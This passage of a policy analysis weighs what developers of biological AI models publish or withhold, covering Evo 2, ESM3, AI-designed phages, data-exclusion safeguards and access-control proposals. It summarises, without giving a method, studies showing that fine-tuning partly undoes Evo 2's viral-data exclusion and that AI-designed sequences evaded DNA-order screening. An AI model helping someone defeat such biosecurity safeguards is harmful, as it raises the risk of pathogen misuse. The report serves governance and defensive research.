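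This assessment accompanied a server release, where DeepMind could filter requests, so it doesn't automatically cover weights that anyone can run unfiltered. That is a fair point in *Nature*'s defense, but it doesn't show that biosecurity explains the original decision, since DeepMind itself gave a commercial reason and promised the weights within days of the protest.

### Substitutes for full publication

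A developer who can't or won't publish everything can show the withheld material only to reviewers. Very few people then see it, so this is the best substitute for publication when the details themselves are hazardous. Reviewers can check that the code matches the paper, look at how the developer tuned the baselines, and run a few tests. But they have limited time and rarely have the computing power to repeat a large training run, and later readers have to trust their judgement. AlphaFold 3's developers did not show the withheld material even to reviewers.

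A web service lets many more people check a model's performance. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* assessed AlphaFold 3 in the 2024 round of the CASP protein-prediction competition, when he could use the model only through the server. So outsiders could test some of DeepMind's claims before the code came out, but not its claims about new drug-like molecules.

Quotas also restrict what a web service can be used for. At ten predictions a day, a study of 10,000 structures would take 1,000 days. DeepMind raised the limit to 20 soon after the launch and later, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins*, to 30, but 10,000 predictions would still take about 333 days. One reader of Retraction Watch thought it ridiculous to complain about the limit, because a dozen students with accounts could run about 7,000 predictions a month. That might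 be enough for a survey of known proteins, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to alter the model or study its internal workings. The developer can also change or close the service, after which nobody can repeat earlier results.

A regulator could use a confidential filing to investigate an accident or question a developer's safety claims, but other scientists can't use it to check a result. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must cover the architecture, the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and the computing power. The Act doesn't list hyperparameters by name, though the more important ones could count as design choices. Officials must protect trade secrets, and the public gets only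 a summary of the training content.

The Act exempts developers from this documentation if they publish the weights under an open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. An exempt developer can therefore keep the training recipe from regulators as well as from scientists. Most biological models probably fall outside the duty because it covers only general-purpose models, which the Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

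Many authors promise to supply material on request. *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant with Their Published Data Sharing Statement* (Gabelica et al., 2022) examined 3,556 articles that the publisher BioMed Central published in January 2019. In 1,792 of them, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues wrote to ask for it, only 254 (14%) replied, and about 7% supplied the data. The rate for hyperparameters might be higher, because an author can send a list of settings in an email, whereas medical data often contain private information that takes work to remove. But requests for either can fail because authors change jobs, lose files or ignore messages from strangers.

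The AlphaFold 3 weights show that a request system can work if somebody runs it properly. DeepMind aims to answer within two or three working days, and Boston University tells its researchers to expect a reply in a few hours to a few days. The conditions still cause extra work, because each user has to request and download a personal copy, according to HKU's *AlphaFold 3*, a guide for users of the University of Hong Kong's computers. Applicants also have no right to the weights, so a scientist DeepMind refuses may be unable to check a published result that others can check.

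A developer who cannot release training data can provide a small public example instead. UK Biobank, a British health-research database, does not allow Abdel-Azim and Lin to publish the genetic records on which they trained HELICS, and they have withheld the trained models for the same reason. They released their code with a demonstration that downloads public data for one chromosome, trains the model and tests its output. The demonstration shows that the method runs from start to finish, but a scientist who wants to check the published scores still needs permission to use UK Biobank. Developers worried about misuse could similarly publish working settings for a small, harmless model, though these might not suit the full-sized one.

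If a paper omits only its hyperparameters, showing them to reviewers and depositing them with an independent archive would be better than promising to supply them on request. An archive doesn't depend on the authors' goodwill, and it can release the hyperparameters to qualified researchers when a result is disputed.

### Safety research and poorer institutions

Some of the scientists who lose out are trying to make these models safer. Data exclusion, for example, works only if a model can't infer what it was never shown. AlQuraishi's group tested whether a model could do this in a harmless case, using OpenFold, its rebuild of AlphaFold 2. Proteins contain coiled stretches called alpha helices and flat ones called beta sheets. AlQuraishi told GEN that a version trained only on helices could still predict the rough geometry of sheets.

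Retraining AlphaFold 2 on different data showed that a model can partly fill a gap in its training data, so developers need to test whether excluding data works instead of assuming that it does. The test doesn't show that a model trained without viruses could design one, which is a much harder task. The retraining would have been much harder if DeepMind had released only the model's weights.

Withholding hyperparameters also hurts poorer institutions more than rich ones. Guo and Henao trained their cell model for about 30 hours on six high-end processors, or 180 processor-hours. At a rental price of $3 per processor-hour, repeating the run with the published settings would cost about $540. If a laboratory had to try 20 settings at full size because small trials proved misleading, it would pay about $10,800. A large company could easily afford this, but a university group in a poor country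 might give up. Wankowicz and colleagues warned in their letter that the cost of training was already leaving much computational research to for-profit companies.

Some restrictions don't hurt these institutions. For a biologist without powerful computers, a free server can be more useful than weights. Griffin and colleagues report that more than 10,000 people have used the free online AlphaFold course, almost a quarter of them in low- and middle-income countries. The server is less useful to scientists in the same countries who want to develop their own methods. They need code, weights and working settings, and can least afford to search for the settings themselves.

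## What developers of biological models have published and held back

No developer is known to have expressly withheld a biological AI model's hyperparameters until it had dealt with the risks of release. Some may have done so without being noticed, because availability statements, in which authors explain where to find their data and code, are scattered over thousands of papers, and authors who leave out a learning rate seldom mention it there. But the developers of the best-known biological models protected them in other ways, chiefly by leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data. The closest case is a study testing that safeguard, whose authors redacted part of their methods but still published several training settings.

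### Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome language model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its collaborators. Garyk Brixi and colleagues described it in a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. It has versions with 1 billion, 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. Its developers published the weights and the training recipe, including the data. According to *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026), the published data contain sequences from bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and from plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another.

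The developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* quotes them as wanting to be sure that their open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The rule also excludes many viruses that don't infect humans, such as those that infect only tomatoes. But it is easy to apply, because the developers only have to know what a virus infects, not how dangerous it is.

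A withheld hyperparameter is secret, whereas many of the excluded viral genomes are in public archives. The developers only kept them out of the training data, so the safeguard depends on the published model being bad at predicting and writing the genomes of these viruses.

Researchers can measure how bad it is with perplexity, which summarizes how well a model predicts each letter of a sequence from the letters before it:

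perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of letters and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the letter that actually came next. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses blindly gives each a probability of 25% and has a perplexity of 4. A model that is always certain and always right has a perplexity of 1. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, by James Black and colleagues, reports a median perplexity of about 3.8 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, equivalent to giving the right letter a probability of about 26%, which is hardly better than guessing. Black and colleagues had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have made the model slightly worse. Evo 2's developers also found that it predicted viruses of eukaryotes less well than bacteriophages.

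The exclusion worked on the model as published, but this doesn't show whether it still works after someone alters the model. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes data filtering as a useful first step but not a complete defence. It concludes that Evo 2's predictions about viruses are currently too unreliable for easy misuse.

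Once the weights were public, withholding the hyperparameters would have added little to the protection provided by the choice of training data. The developers also published the training recipe, so they evidently relied on that choice of data as the safeguard.

### ESM3

EvolutionaryScale, an AI start-up, took similar precautions with its protein language model ESM3. It published a filtered version, ESM3-open, and held back the larger versions. The company removed sequences found only in viruses from the open version's training data. It also removed sequences, viral or not, from organisms and poisons on the Select Agents and Toxins List, which the US government uses to regulate dangerous biological material. This filtering limits what the model can learn about these proteins. The company also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins, which takes away a convenient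 way to ask for such proteins.

At a workshop whose proceedings the National Academies published as *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale described how the company had reached these decisions. The company first tests a model itself on tasks that bear on risk, such as predicting the structure of viral proteins or how well a mutated protein works. It uses harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks, and it also checks how much a precaution such as leaving out data reduces the risk. Outside experts then assess whether the model makes harm more likely or easier to commit, and whether the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risks.

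If the model needs safeguards, the company can offer access only through an API, filter certain sequences, restrict the model to vetted partners, or release it in stages. Sofroniew's list of these measures does not include withholding hyperparameters.

Filtering left most of ESM3's usefulness intact but made it worse at some tasks, including predicting viral fitness, which is how well a virus with a given mutation can reproduce. "This decision came with tradeoffs," he said, because many researchers use such models to study viruses and develop vaccines. Unless somebody trains the model further on the viral data, these researchers have to use another tool. They could recover a withheld learning rate, by contrast, just by obtaining the missing document.

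Sofroniew said that the company would continue to weigh the risks and benefits of including such sequences in future models. He didn't specify what finding would change the decision, so outsiders can't tell when the precaution should end. The company consults others but makes the decision itself. Sofroniew discussed the open version but didn't explain why the company withheld the larger ones. A start-up whose business is developing models has a commercial reason to withhold them, and the safety reasons for filtering the open version may not apply to the larger ones.

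### Bacteriophages designed with Evo

In September 2025 a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute posted a preprint about whole virus genomes written by AI, later published in a journal as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026). The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design bacteriophages resembling ΦX174, a small, well-studied phage with 11 genes. It fine-tuned both models on about 15,000 sequences from the same family of phages, generated thousands of candidate genomes and tested nearly 300 in the laboratory, 16 of which produced working phages.

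The work had a medical aim. Doctors can treat some bacterial infections with phages, but bacteria evolve resistance to them. A mixture of the designed phages overcame two bacterial strains that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a similar mixture of natural phages did not.

For a developer deciding what to withhold, the fine-tuning settings matter more here than the original training settings, because fine-tuning turned general models into specialised ones. A cautious team could have withheld only the fine-tuning settings, but King and colleagues included them in the preprint.

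The paper then spent almost nine months in review before *Science* accepted it in June 2026, which gave the authors and editors time to reconsider. The published version restricts very little. Its availability statement directs readers to public copies of the fine-tuning data, the code for fine-tuning and generating genomes, the two fine-tuned models and the designed genomes. Only newly made laboratory materials require a request to the authors. The preprint had been public for 11 months when the article appeared in August 2026, so deleting the settings from the journal version would not have hidden them from anyone determined to find them.

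Stanford and the Arc Institute have applied for a patent on the design methods, naming King and Hie as inventors, so the team also had a commercial interest in the work. That interest gave them no reason for secrecy, because a patent lets its owner publish a method and still charge others for using it. This may be one reason the team could publish so much more than the developers of AlphaFold 3, who withheld code and weights for a model with commercial value in drug discovery.

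For safety, King and colleagues relied on choices they had made before publication. They designed phages, which attack only bacteria, used a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host, and did not train the models on viruses that infect people. They advised anyone who designs whole genomes in future to consult safety and security specialists throughout the project. They also wrote that the ability to generate phage genomes calls for discussion of governance and ways to prevent misuse, but they did not specify what that discussion would have to conclude before somebody could responsibly train on human viruses. King told Live Science, in *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, that the method was "quite challenging and requires a lot of expertise and time", and that older methods would be easier for somebody who wanted to make a dangerous virus.

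In the *Science* paper, King and colleagues write that data exclusion prevents the pretrained Evo 2 models from designing viruses of eukaryotes. Nine months earlier, Black and colleagues had concluded that exclusion is unlikely to be fully robust. Both claims can be right, because the first is about the model as published and the second, which matters more for an open-weight model, is about what people can do to it afterwards.

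### A test of data exclusion with redacted methods

Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on publicly available sequences of the kind its developers had left out of its training data. They found that this can partly restore the abilities the exclusion had removed, though specialised software still did better on the one practical task they tried. They measured only how well the model predicts and did not test whether it can generate working genomes.

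Their paper's account of the methods begins with a warning that, because of concerns about information hazards, "some details have been redacted from the Methods section" and the code is not public. Readers can obtain the code from the authors "by reasonable request".

Despite the redaction, the paper still gives several ordinary optimisation settings, including the learning rate and the weight decay. The note doesn't identify what the researchers removed, so readers can't tell from it whether they considered other settings dangerous. But they had a specific hazard in mind and were willing to redact, and they still saw no need to withhold the learning rate. This was probably sensible, since a learning rate for fine-tuning contains no biological information and is easy to find by trial and error.

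The note gives little detail about the conditions for release. It mentions information hazards without describing them, which may be unavoidable. The authors decide which requests are reasonable, but they give no criteria and set no date for reviewing the redactions. A scientist who is refused has nobody else to ask. The arrangement will work if the authors respond to requests and judge them well, but many authors who promise to supply material on request never do.

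Other defenders are the people most likely to need the missing details. If Evo 2's developers invented a safeguard meant to survive fine-tuning, they would want to run the same test on it, and small differences in the method could change the result. These two groups had a connection that few other defenders have, because Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a professor of medicine at Stanford and one of Black's co-authors, had advised on the safety of the models used in the phage study.

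Black and colleagues also want what they call rule-out evaluations, which would show with enough confidence that a model can't cause a particular harm. The usual practice is red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model do something dangerous. If they succeed, the danger is real, but if they fail, they may just have missed it. How much a clean result is worth depends on the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models it detects. Suppose that one model in ten of a certain kind is dangerous and that the test never raises a false alarm. With sensitivity s, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous after all is

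0.1 × (1 − s) / (0.1 × (1 − s) + 0.9)

If the test detects half of the dangerous models, this chance is 5.3%. If it detects 99%, the chance is about 0.1%.

Such a test would suit a developer who wants to withhold details until the risks have been dealt with, because the developer could state the required sensitivity in advance and publish when the model passes. Measuring the sensitivity is difficult, because evaluators would need a collection of models known to be dangerous, and building one would create the hazard they want to exclude. They could use harmless stand-ins instead, as EvolutionaryScale does, but then they have to assume that a test which works on the stand-ins also works on dangerous models. Black and colleagues hope for evaluations that others can reproduce across many models, but their own redactions make their test harder to reproduce. Any evaluation with hazardous details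 would face the same conflict.

### Microsoft's study of DNA screening

A Microsoft study is the closest example of publishing after a risk has been reduced, although the researchers were testing screening software, not releasing a new model. Many companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check who the customer is and compare the ordered sequence with sequences known to be dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues found that AI-designed sequences could get past this comparison, and published their results in *Science* in October 2025.

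They first told trusted experts and professional organisations, as is the practice in computer security, and started a joint effort to repair the software. Horvitz said that patches were rolled out around the world within months. The paper appeared only after that. Live Science reports that about 3% of the potentially dangerous sequences still got past the patched software, averaged over four widely used screening tools.

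Other scientists needed the data and code to check the findings, but some of that material could have helped somebody evade the repaired software. Horvitz described "an obvious tension in the air among peer reviewers" over how to publish the work. The authors published the paper and put the sensitive data and code into tiers with restricted access. Researchers who want this material apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a neutral third party that assesses each request. Microsoft set up an endowment to pay for the service and for hosting the data.

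*Science*'s editors agreed to the arrangement. Tessa Alexanian, who works on a DNA-screening tool at IBBIS, called it "an experiment" and said it was the first time a leading scientific journal had endorsed this way of sharing data. The scheme fills a gap that had existed since at least 2012, when the H5N1 influenza papers were published in full partly because there was no system for sharing sensitive methods with vetted readers.

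The scheme has two advantages over asking the authors. IBBIS has no stake in whether a critic confirms or refutes the findings, and an endowment can outlast the careers of the people who did the work. Microsoft could afford the scheme for a single study, but a university group with a similar problem might not. A third party can only judge whether an applicant seems trustworthy, and once an approved researcher has copied the data, IBBIS depends on that person to keep them safe.

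The study had most of the elements of a workable release condition. It demonstrated a specific risk. The patches addressed that risk, and engineers could test how many sequences the repaired software still missed. The paper came out after the repair, as in coordinated disclosure, and IBBIS controls access to the material that remained sensitive. Little of this applies to withholding a learning rate, because a learning rate exposes no flaw that anyone could patch.

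### Reviewers and their tolerance for risk

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer that worked with Microsoft on the study, told the National Academies workshop how review had shaped the report. According to the workshop's proceedings, reviewers disagreed widely about what was dangerous, each judging by their own tolerance for risk. The most risk-averse reviewers also tended to have the most influence, because authors removed information until every reviewer was satisfied.

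In effect, every reviewer had a veto, which reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most cautious person decides for the group. Suppose five reviewers judge independently whether a harmless detail should be removed, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If one objection is enough, there is a 41% chance that the authors have to remove the detail, by the same calculation as for five developers who might each publish. If three objections are needed, the chance is under 1%. But a veto is safer than majority rule when the detail is dangerous. If each reviewer has an 80% chance of recognizing the danger, the detail stays in 0.03% of the time under a veto and about 6% of the time under majority rule.

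| Rule | A harmless detail is removed | A dangerous detail is published |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 41% | 0.03% |
| Three of five must object | 0.9% | 5.8% |

A veto is therefore reasonable if publishing a dangerous detail would be far worse than withholding many harmless ones. Ordinary training settings are rarely dangerous, so a veto mainly leads to withholding them needlessly. The figures also depend on reviewers making mistakes independently. If they have all read the same alarming article, they will make the same mistakes, and a second opinion will add less than calculated.

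Sofroniew said that ESM3's outside reviewers agreed fairly easily, which he thought might be because EvolutionaryScale had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks and set aside hypothetical ones. Clear instructions probably do reduce disagreement, but these also decided part of the outcome in advance by excluding risks that may become real while the weights are still in circulation. The two reviews also differed in subject, since the Microsoft reviewers were assessing a weakness that somebody had already demonstrated, while ESM3's reviewers were assessing a model from which the company had removed the most worrying data.

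Diggans argued that the field needs "more formal norms" for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, and a shared vocabulary so that people don't misunderstand each other. He also pointed out that scientists can't make the AI-designed proteins in a laboratory to find out whether they are good weapons, so even with such norms, reviewers who disagree often have no test to show who is right. Another participant, Héctor García Martín of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggested running risky experiments under strict controls in government facilities. That could settle some disagreements, but only in the few cases important enough to justify the danger and expense.

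### Why the settings mostly stayed public

The developers and researchers took different precautions, but none relied mainly on withholding hyperparameters. A biological model learns about viruses from its training data, so removing that data limits the model itself, which hiding the learning rate can't do. A team that publishes working code, as King and colleagues did, would also have to remove the settings deliberately, and users could often replace them with the defaults for a similar model.

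Authors who restrict part of a release generally choose what others could use immediately. For example, *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in general language models rather than biological models, introduces BioSafe-Guard, a classifier meant to reduce those risks. The training code is public, but the fine-tuned weights and the test prompts are available only to verified researchers. Recipients of the prompts must promise not to share them or use them to produce biological agents. This is the reverse of publishing weights and withholding hyperparameters, and it makes more sense as a precaution.

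Withholding hyperparameters could still help if the developers have also withheld the weights and the hyperparameters were expensive to find. Of the models described here, the larger versions of ESM3 come closest to meeting both conditions, but Sofroniew did not say that their hyperparameters were withheld for safety.

The table below compares the five cases. "Release condition" means what would lead the developers or authors to supply what they held back or left out.

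| Case | Weights | Code | Data | Hyperparameters | Stated reason for restrictions | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | Published | Published | Published, but without viruses of eukaryotes | Published with the recipe | To avoid spreading the ability to design human viruses | None stated |
| ESM3 | Open version published, larger versions kept back | Published for the open version | Viral sequences and listed agents and toxins left out of the open version | Not among the safeguards the company described | To make the open version less capable with viruses and toxins | None beyond a promise to keep weighing risks and benefits |
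| Phages designed with Evo | Fine-tuned models published | Published | Fine-tuning data published, with no human viruses | Printed in the preprint | Safety, for leaving out human viruses | None stated beyond wider discussion |
| Fine-tuning test by Black and colleagues | No release announced | On request | Described in outline | Partly printed | Information hazards | A request the authors consider reasonable |
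| Microsoft's screening study | No new model | Partly restricted | Partly restricted | Not applicable | The material could help someone get round the repaired software | IBBIS approves the application |

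## The dispute over openness for biological models

The developers of Evo 2, ESM3 and AlphaFold 3 decided for themselves what to publish, and scientists disagree about whether developers should keep that freedom. Some want openness with rare exceptions, and some doubt that the danger is real enough to justify restrictions. Others want controls on data, on finished models, or on projects before they start. They rarely discuss hyperparameters, but each position has implications for whether developers should publish them.

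### Openness as the default

Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, argued at the National Academies workshop in 2025 that scientists should share their work by default, "unless there's very, very specific needs to have controlled access". His main reason was that open sharing has helped biological AI tools improve quickly. The efforts to rebuild AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3 support his argument, since every team started from what DeepMind had published.

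Gitter accepted that some research may be too harmful to do at all, but he thought developers should settle that question long before publication. He also wanted them to consult a broad group of outside experts before releasing a model. He pointed out that older software without AI can do about as well as AI models on some tasks, such as predicting how a virus will behave. Where that is true, publishing a new model adds less risk than its novelty suggests.

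Other participants worried that a default of openness means judging each release alone, while the danger may come from a combination of releases. If one study shows how to get from A to B and the next shows how to get from B to C, somebody has to ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. Judging each publication alone does have this weakness. But almost any harmless result could be part of some harmful combination, so the argument justifies withholding a result only if somebody can describe the combination.

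Under Gitter's rule, developers would publish hyperparameters and training code unless someone identified a specific need to control them. An ordinary learning rate would almost never need to be controlled, but the settings for a model too dangerous to release might.

### Doubts about the evidence of risk

Aidan Peppin and colleagues questioned how real the danger was in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They reviewed research on whether AI could help someone cause biological harm, either through language models that supply information and plans or through biological models that help design something new. They found the studies immature, often speculative, and limited in their methods and transparency. They concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk, and they called for more rigorous tests. If they were right, restrictions would certainly have hindered science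 without any demonstrated benefit.

Since then, King and colleagues have made working bacteriophages from genomes written by a model, which shows that models can design whole viral genomes, at least for small viruses that infect bacteria. Black and colleagues have shown that fine-tuning can partly restore what Evo 2's developers left out. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model was also better than the original at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

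Other findings support the sceptics. Microsoft's researchers got AI-designed sequences past the software that screens DNA orders, but *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) reports that such redesigned proteins were not active enough in laboratory tests.

The later results therefore overturn part of the sceptical case. Biological models can do more than they could in 2024, so an assessment of that year's models isn't enough to decide what to do about those of 2026. But none of these experiments shows that a model enabled someone to cause harm they couldn't have caused otherwise, and laboratory work is still a large obstacle. Sceptics can fairly ask for such evidence before accepting broad restrictions, though supporters of precaution can reply that the weights will have been public for years by the time it exists.

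Peppin and colleagues reviewed whether models add risk, not which parts of a release to withhold. Anyone applying their standard to hyperparameters would want a test showing that withholding them stops people from rebuilding a dangerous model, but nobody has run such a test on a biological model.

### Controls on new pathogen data

A third group wants to restrict a narrow band of data and leave nearly everything else open. In 2025 scientists met at Asilomar in California, 50 years after geneticists agreed there on safety rules for recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers afterwards endorsed an appeal for data controls to keep AI from being used for purposes such as developing biological weapons. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues) took up the idea in *Science* in February 2026, and the companion paper by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues proposes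 five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The researchers endorsed controls in general, before the levels existed, so they don't necessarily support this scheme.

*AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by several members of the group, asked governments to evaluate the models themselves and impose safety measures where an evaluation showed a need. The newer proposal focuses on training data because a model's abilities depend closely on it, as with ESM3 and Evo 2. Data may also be easier to control than coding skill or computing power, which are becoming easier to obtain, because new biological data still take money and expertise to produce.

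| Level | What the data could teach an AI system | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who used the data and limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that can cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Users with accredited identities, who log in with hardware keys |
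| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity than natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment with the strictest controls |

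The first restricted level is as broad as Evo 2's exclusion rule and covers even tomato viruses. The bacteriophage sequences that King and colleagues used for fine-tuning would stay at BDL-0. The higher levels mostly cover functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus or mutation does. These measurements are harder to produce than sequences, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues assume they are particularly useful for training a dangerous model.

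The top two levels require a secure environment, usually called a trusted research environment, where scientists submit code to run on the data but never download the data. Staff check the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers in England controlled access to health records, already works this way. A scientist could train a model inside such an environment but could not take out the weights if the training data were highly hazardous.

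Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The head of a research project would classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would also apply to private companies, unlike most US research oversight, which covers only institutions that take government money. These details respond to complaints about earlier systems. For instance, committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and their refusals are hard to challenge.

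The most serious objection is that the proposal covers only newly created data. Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences that were already public, and the new rules would not have stopped them. Supporters can answer that the most useful functional data mostly don't exist yet, so the rules could still protect them. This holds only if models need functional data, and Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They write that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences. Other countries would also have to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere.

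The levels classify data and don't mention hyperparameters or training code, but the proposal tends to support publishing both. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues expect that people will worry less about open models if the data needed for harmful fine-tuning are secure. Some research environments also keep a public log of every job that scientists run on the data, and the log of a training run could well include its hyperparameters. The learning rate would then be public, while access to the data, which are much harder to replace, would remain restricted.

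### Managed access to finished models

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation in Washington, proposes controlling access to the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out four levels of risk, with stricter conditions at each higher level. It also distinguishes between giving someone the full model (code, data and weights) and giving them only API access.

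| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of protein or genome sequences that nobody has validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that redesigns a virus used in gene therapy to evade existing immunity, and probably wouldn't work for other viruses | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
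| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A developer might check a user's email address and affiliation with a relevant institution to establish that the user is identifiable and legitimate. A user who needs a reason for access might also have to show identification or join a video call, and provide evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications. For a specific project, the developer would look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Users could share a level 2 model only with other legitimate users, and could not share models at levels 3 and 4.

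The main argument for this approach is that developers can supervise a model only while they control it. Anyone with the weights can remove a built-in safeguard, but a developer who runs an API can screen requests and notice unusual patterns of use. Carter and Butchello add that an API can make a model more accessible, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install it.

The proposal is partly compatible with the position of Gitter, who was among the experts who commented on the report, because it would leave models at the lowest level completely open. The disagreement is mainly about level 2. Evo 2 resembles the example at that level, so its developers would probably have to check who downloads it, although the missing viral data might justify a lower rating. At present, anyone can download it.

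Critics can object that these checks stop only careless people. A determined impostor can obtain a university email address, and an approved user can leak the weights in breach of the licence. Hanke and colleagues accept that data and code under managed access can be copied illegally. The checks are still useful if they deter some people and leave a record of others, but they give no protection once a model has leaked. Many developers also lack the expertise to rate their own models, and Carter and Butchello acknowledge that there is no established method for doing so.

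Carter and Butchello discuss code, data and weights separately and count a model's architecture and algorithms as part of its code. They have no separate category for hyperparameters, which would presumably fall under code too. They write that a competent user with open code, open training data and enough computing power can create a model of equivalent performance. This assumes that the user can find the hyperparameters in the code or work them out. They suggest publishing code and data without weights to control access, and they rely on the cost of computing as the obstacle to recreating the model.

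They note that access to the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution, for example when a journal reviews a paper. A platform could also set different conditions for the code, the data and the weights. Someone who wanted to restrict hyperparameters could do so within the framework, but would have to explain why hyperparameters need more protection than the rest of the code.

### Review before training

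Hanke and colleagues think most proposals come too late. Developers who consider risks only after training a model have already spent the money and are under pressure to publish. In one survey of more than 1,100 biological models, fewer than 1.5% had any safeguard against misuse. Hanke and colleagues therefore want a review of risks and benefits before training begins.

Such a review is easier for biological models than for general language models, whose abilities are harder to foresee. Developers often build a biological model for one purpose. EVEScape's developers, for example, set out to predict which viral mutations evade immunity, so the model's potential for dual use was foreseeable.

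A model would be reviewed if it is reasonably expected to have a dangerous ability or if its developers plan to train it on data from BDL-1 to BDL-4. Reviewers would assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the results and recommend precautions. Hanke and colleagues expect this to affect only a small fraction of models.

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts how a family of human viruses will evolve, so that vaccine makers can prepare. The reviewers would consider how severe the harm from misuse could be, how many viruses the model would cover, and whether it would outperform existing public models. Data that only this team has would raise the risk score, because nobody else could train an equivalent model. A plan to publish the weights would also raise it. The team would have to explain how and when the model would improve vaccines, and whether a less risky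 method could do the same. The reviewers might approve the project on condition that the team leaves some data out or offers the finished model only to vetted users.

This proposal comes closest to recommending that developers withhold training details. Hanke and colleagues list withholding weights, data, or code for training or running the model among the less burdensome precautions. They also suggest omitting methodological details that are useful for misuse or could serve as a blueprint for dangerous work, but they don't name hyperparameters. The complete training recipe for a high-risk model could be such a blueprint, but a standard learning rate alone could not. They call for rigorous studies of how well each precaution works, which would have to include omitting methodological details.

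An early review could also prevent the open-ended promises that developers have made in the past. Hanke and colleagues recommend "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees before training that a certain test result will lead to a certain restriction. A developer could also use this method in reverse, by agreeing to publish the full training recipe if the finished model fails to outperform public tools on a specified set of dangerous tasks. The developer would then set the condition before it had any results to protect.

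The proposal's weakness is that it relies on predictions and on people with a stake in the answer. A university scientist who wants to build a model would have to report it for review, perhaps at the risk of losing funding. A company's reviewers might put its commercial interests first. Experts also disagree about what somebody could "reasonably anticipate". Hanke and colleagues suggest having at least two independent reviewers examine each case and keeping an anonymous register of decisions to show where reviewers differ. These measures should make reviews more consistent, but they can't help with a project that nobody reports. Slow reviews could also drive work to countries with weaker oversight.

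### How OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind is an example of managed access run by a large company. It is a family of language models specialised for life sciences research, so it is closer to ChatGPT than to a genome model such as Evo 2. It can review literature, analyse genetic data and plan experiments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports a test on unpublished RNA sequences with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what a sequence does.

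OpenAI launched the model in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users on secure systems. OpenAI's *Request access*, an application form from this preview stage, also required each organisation to designate a person responsible for safety and the person submitting the form to pass a government ID check. In September OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide.

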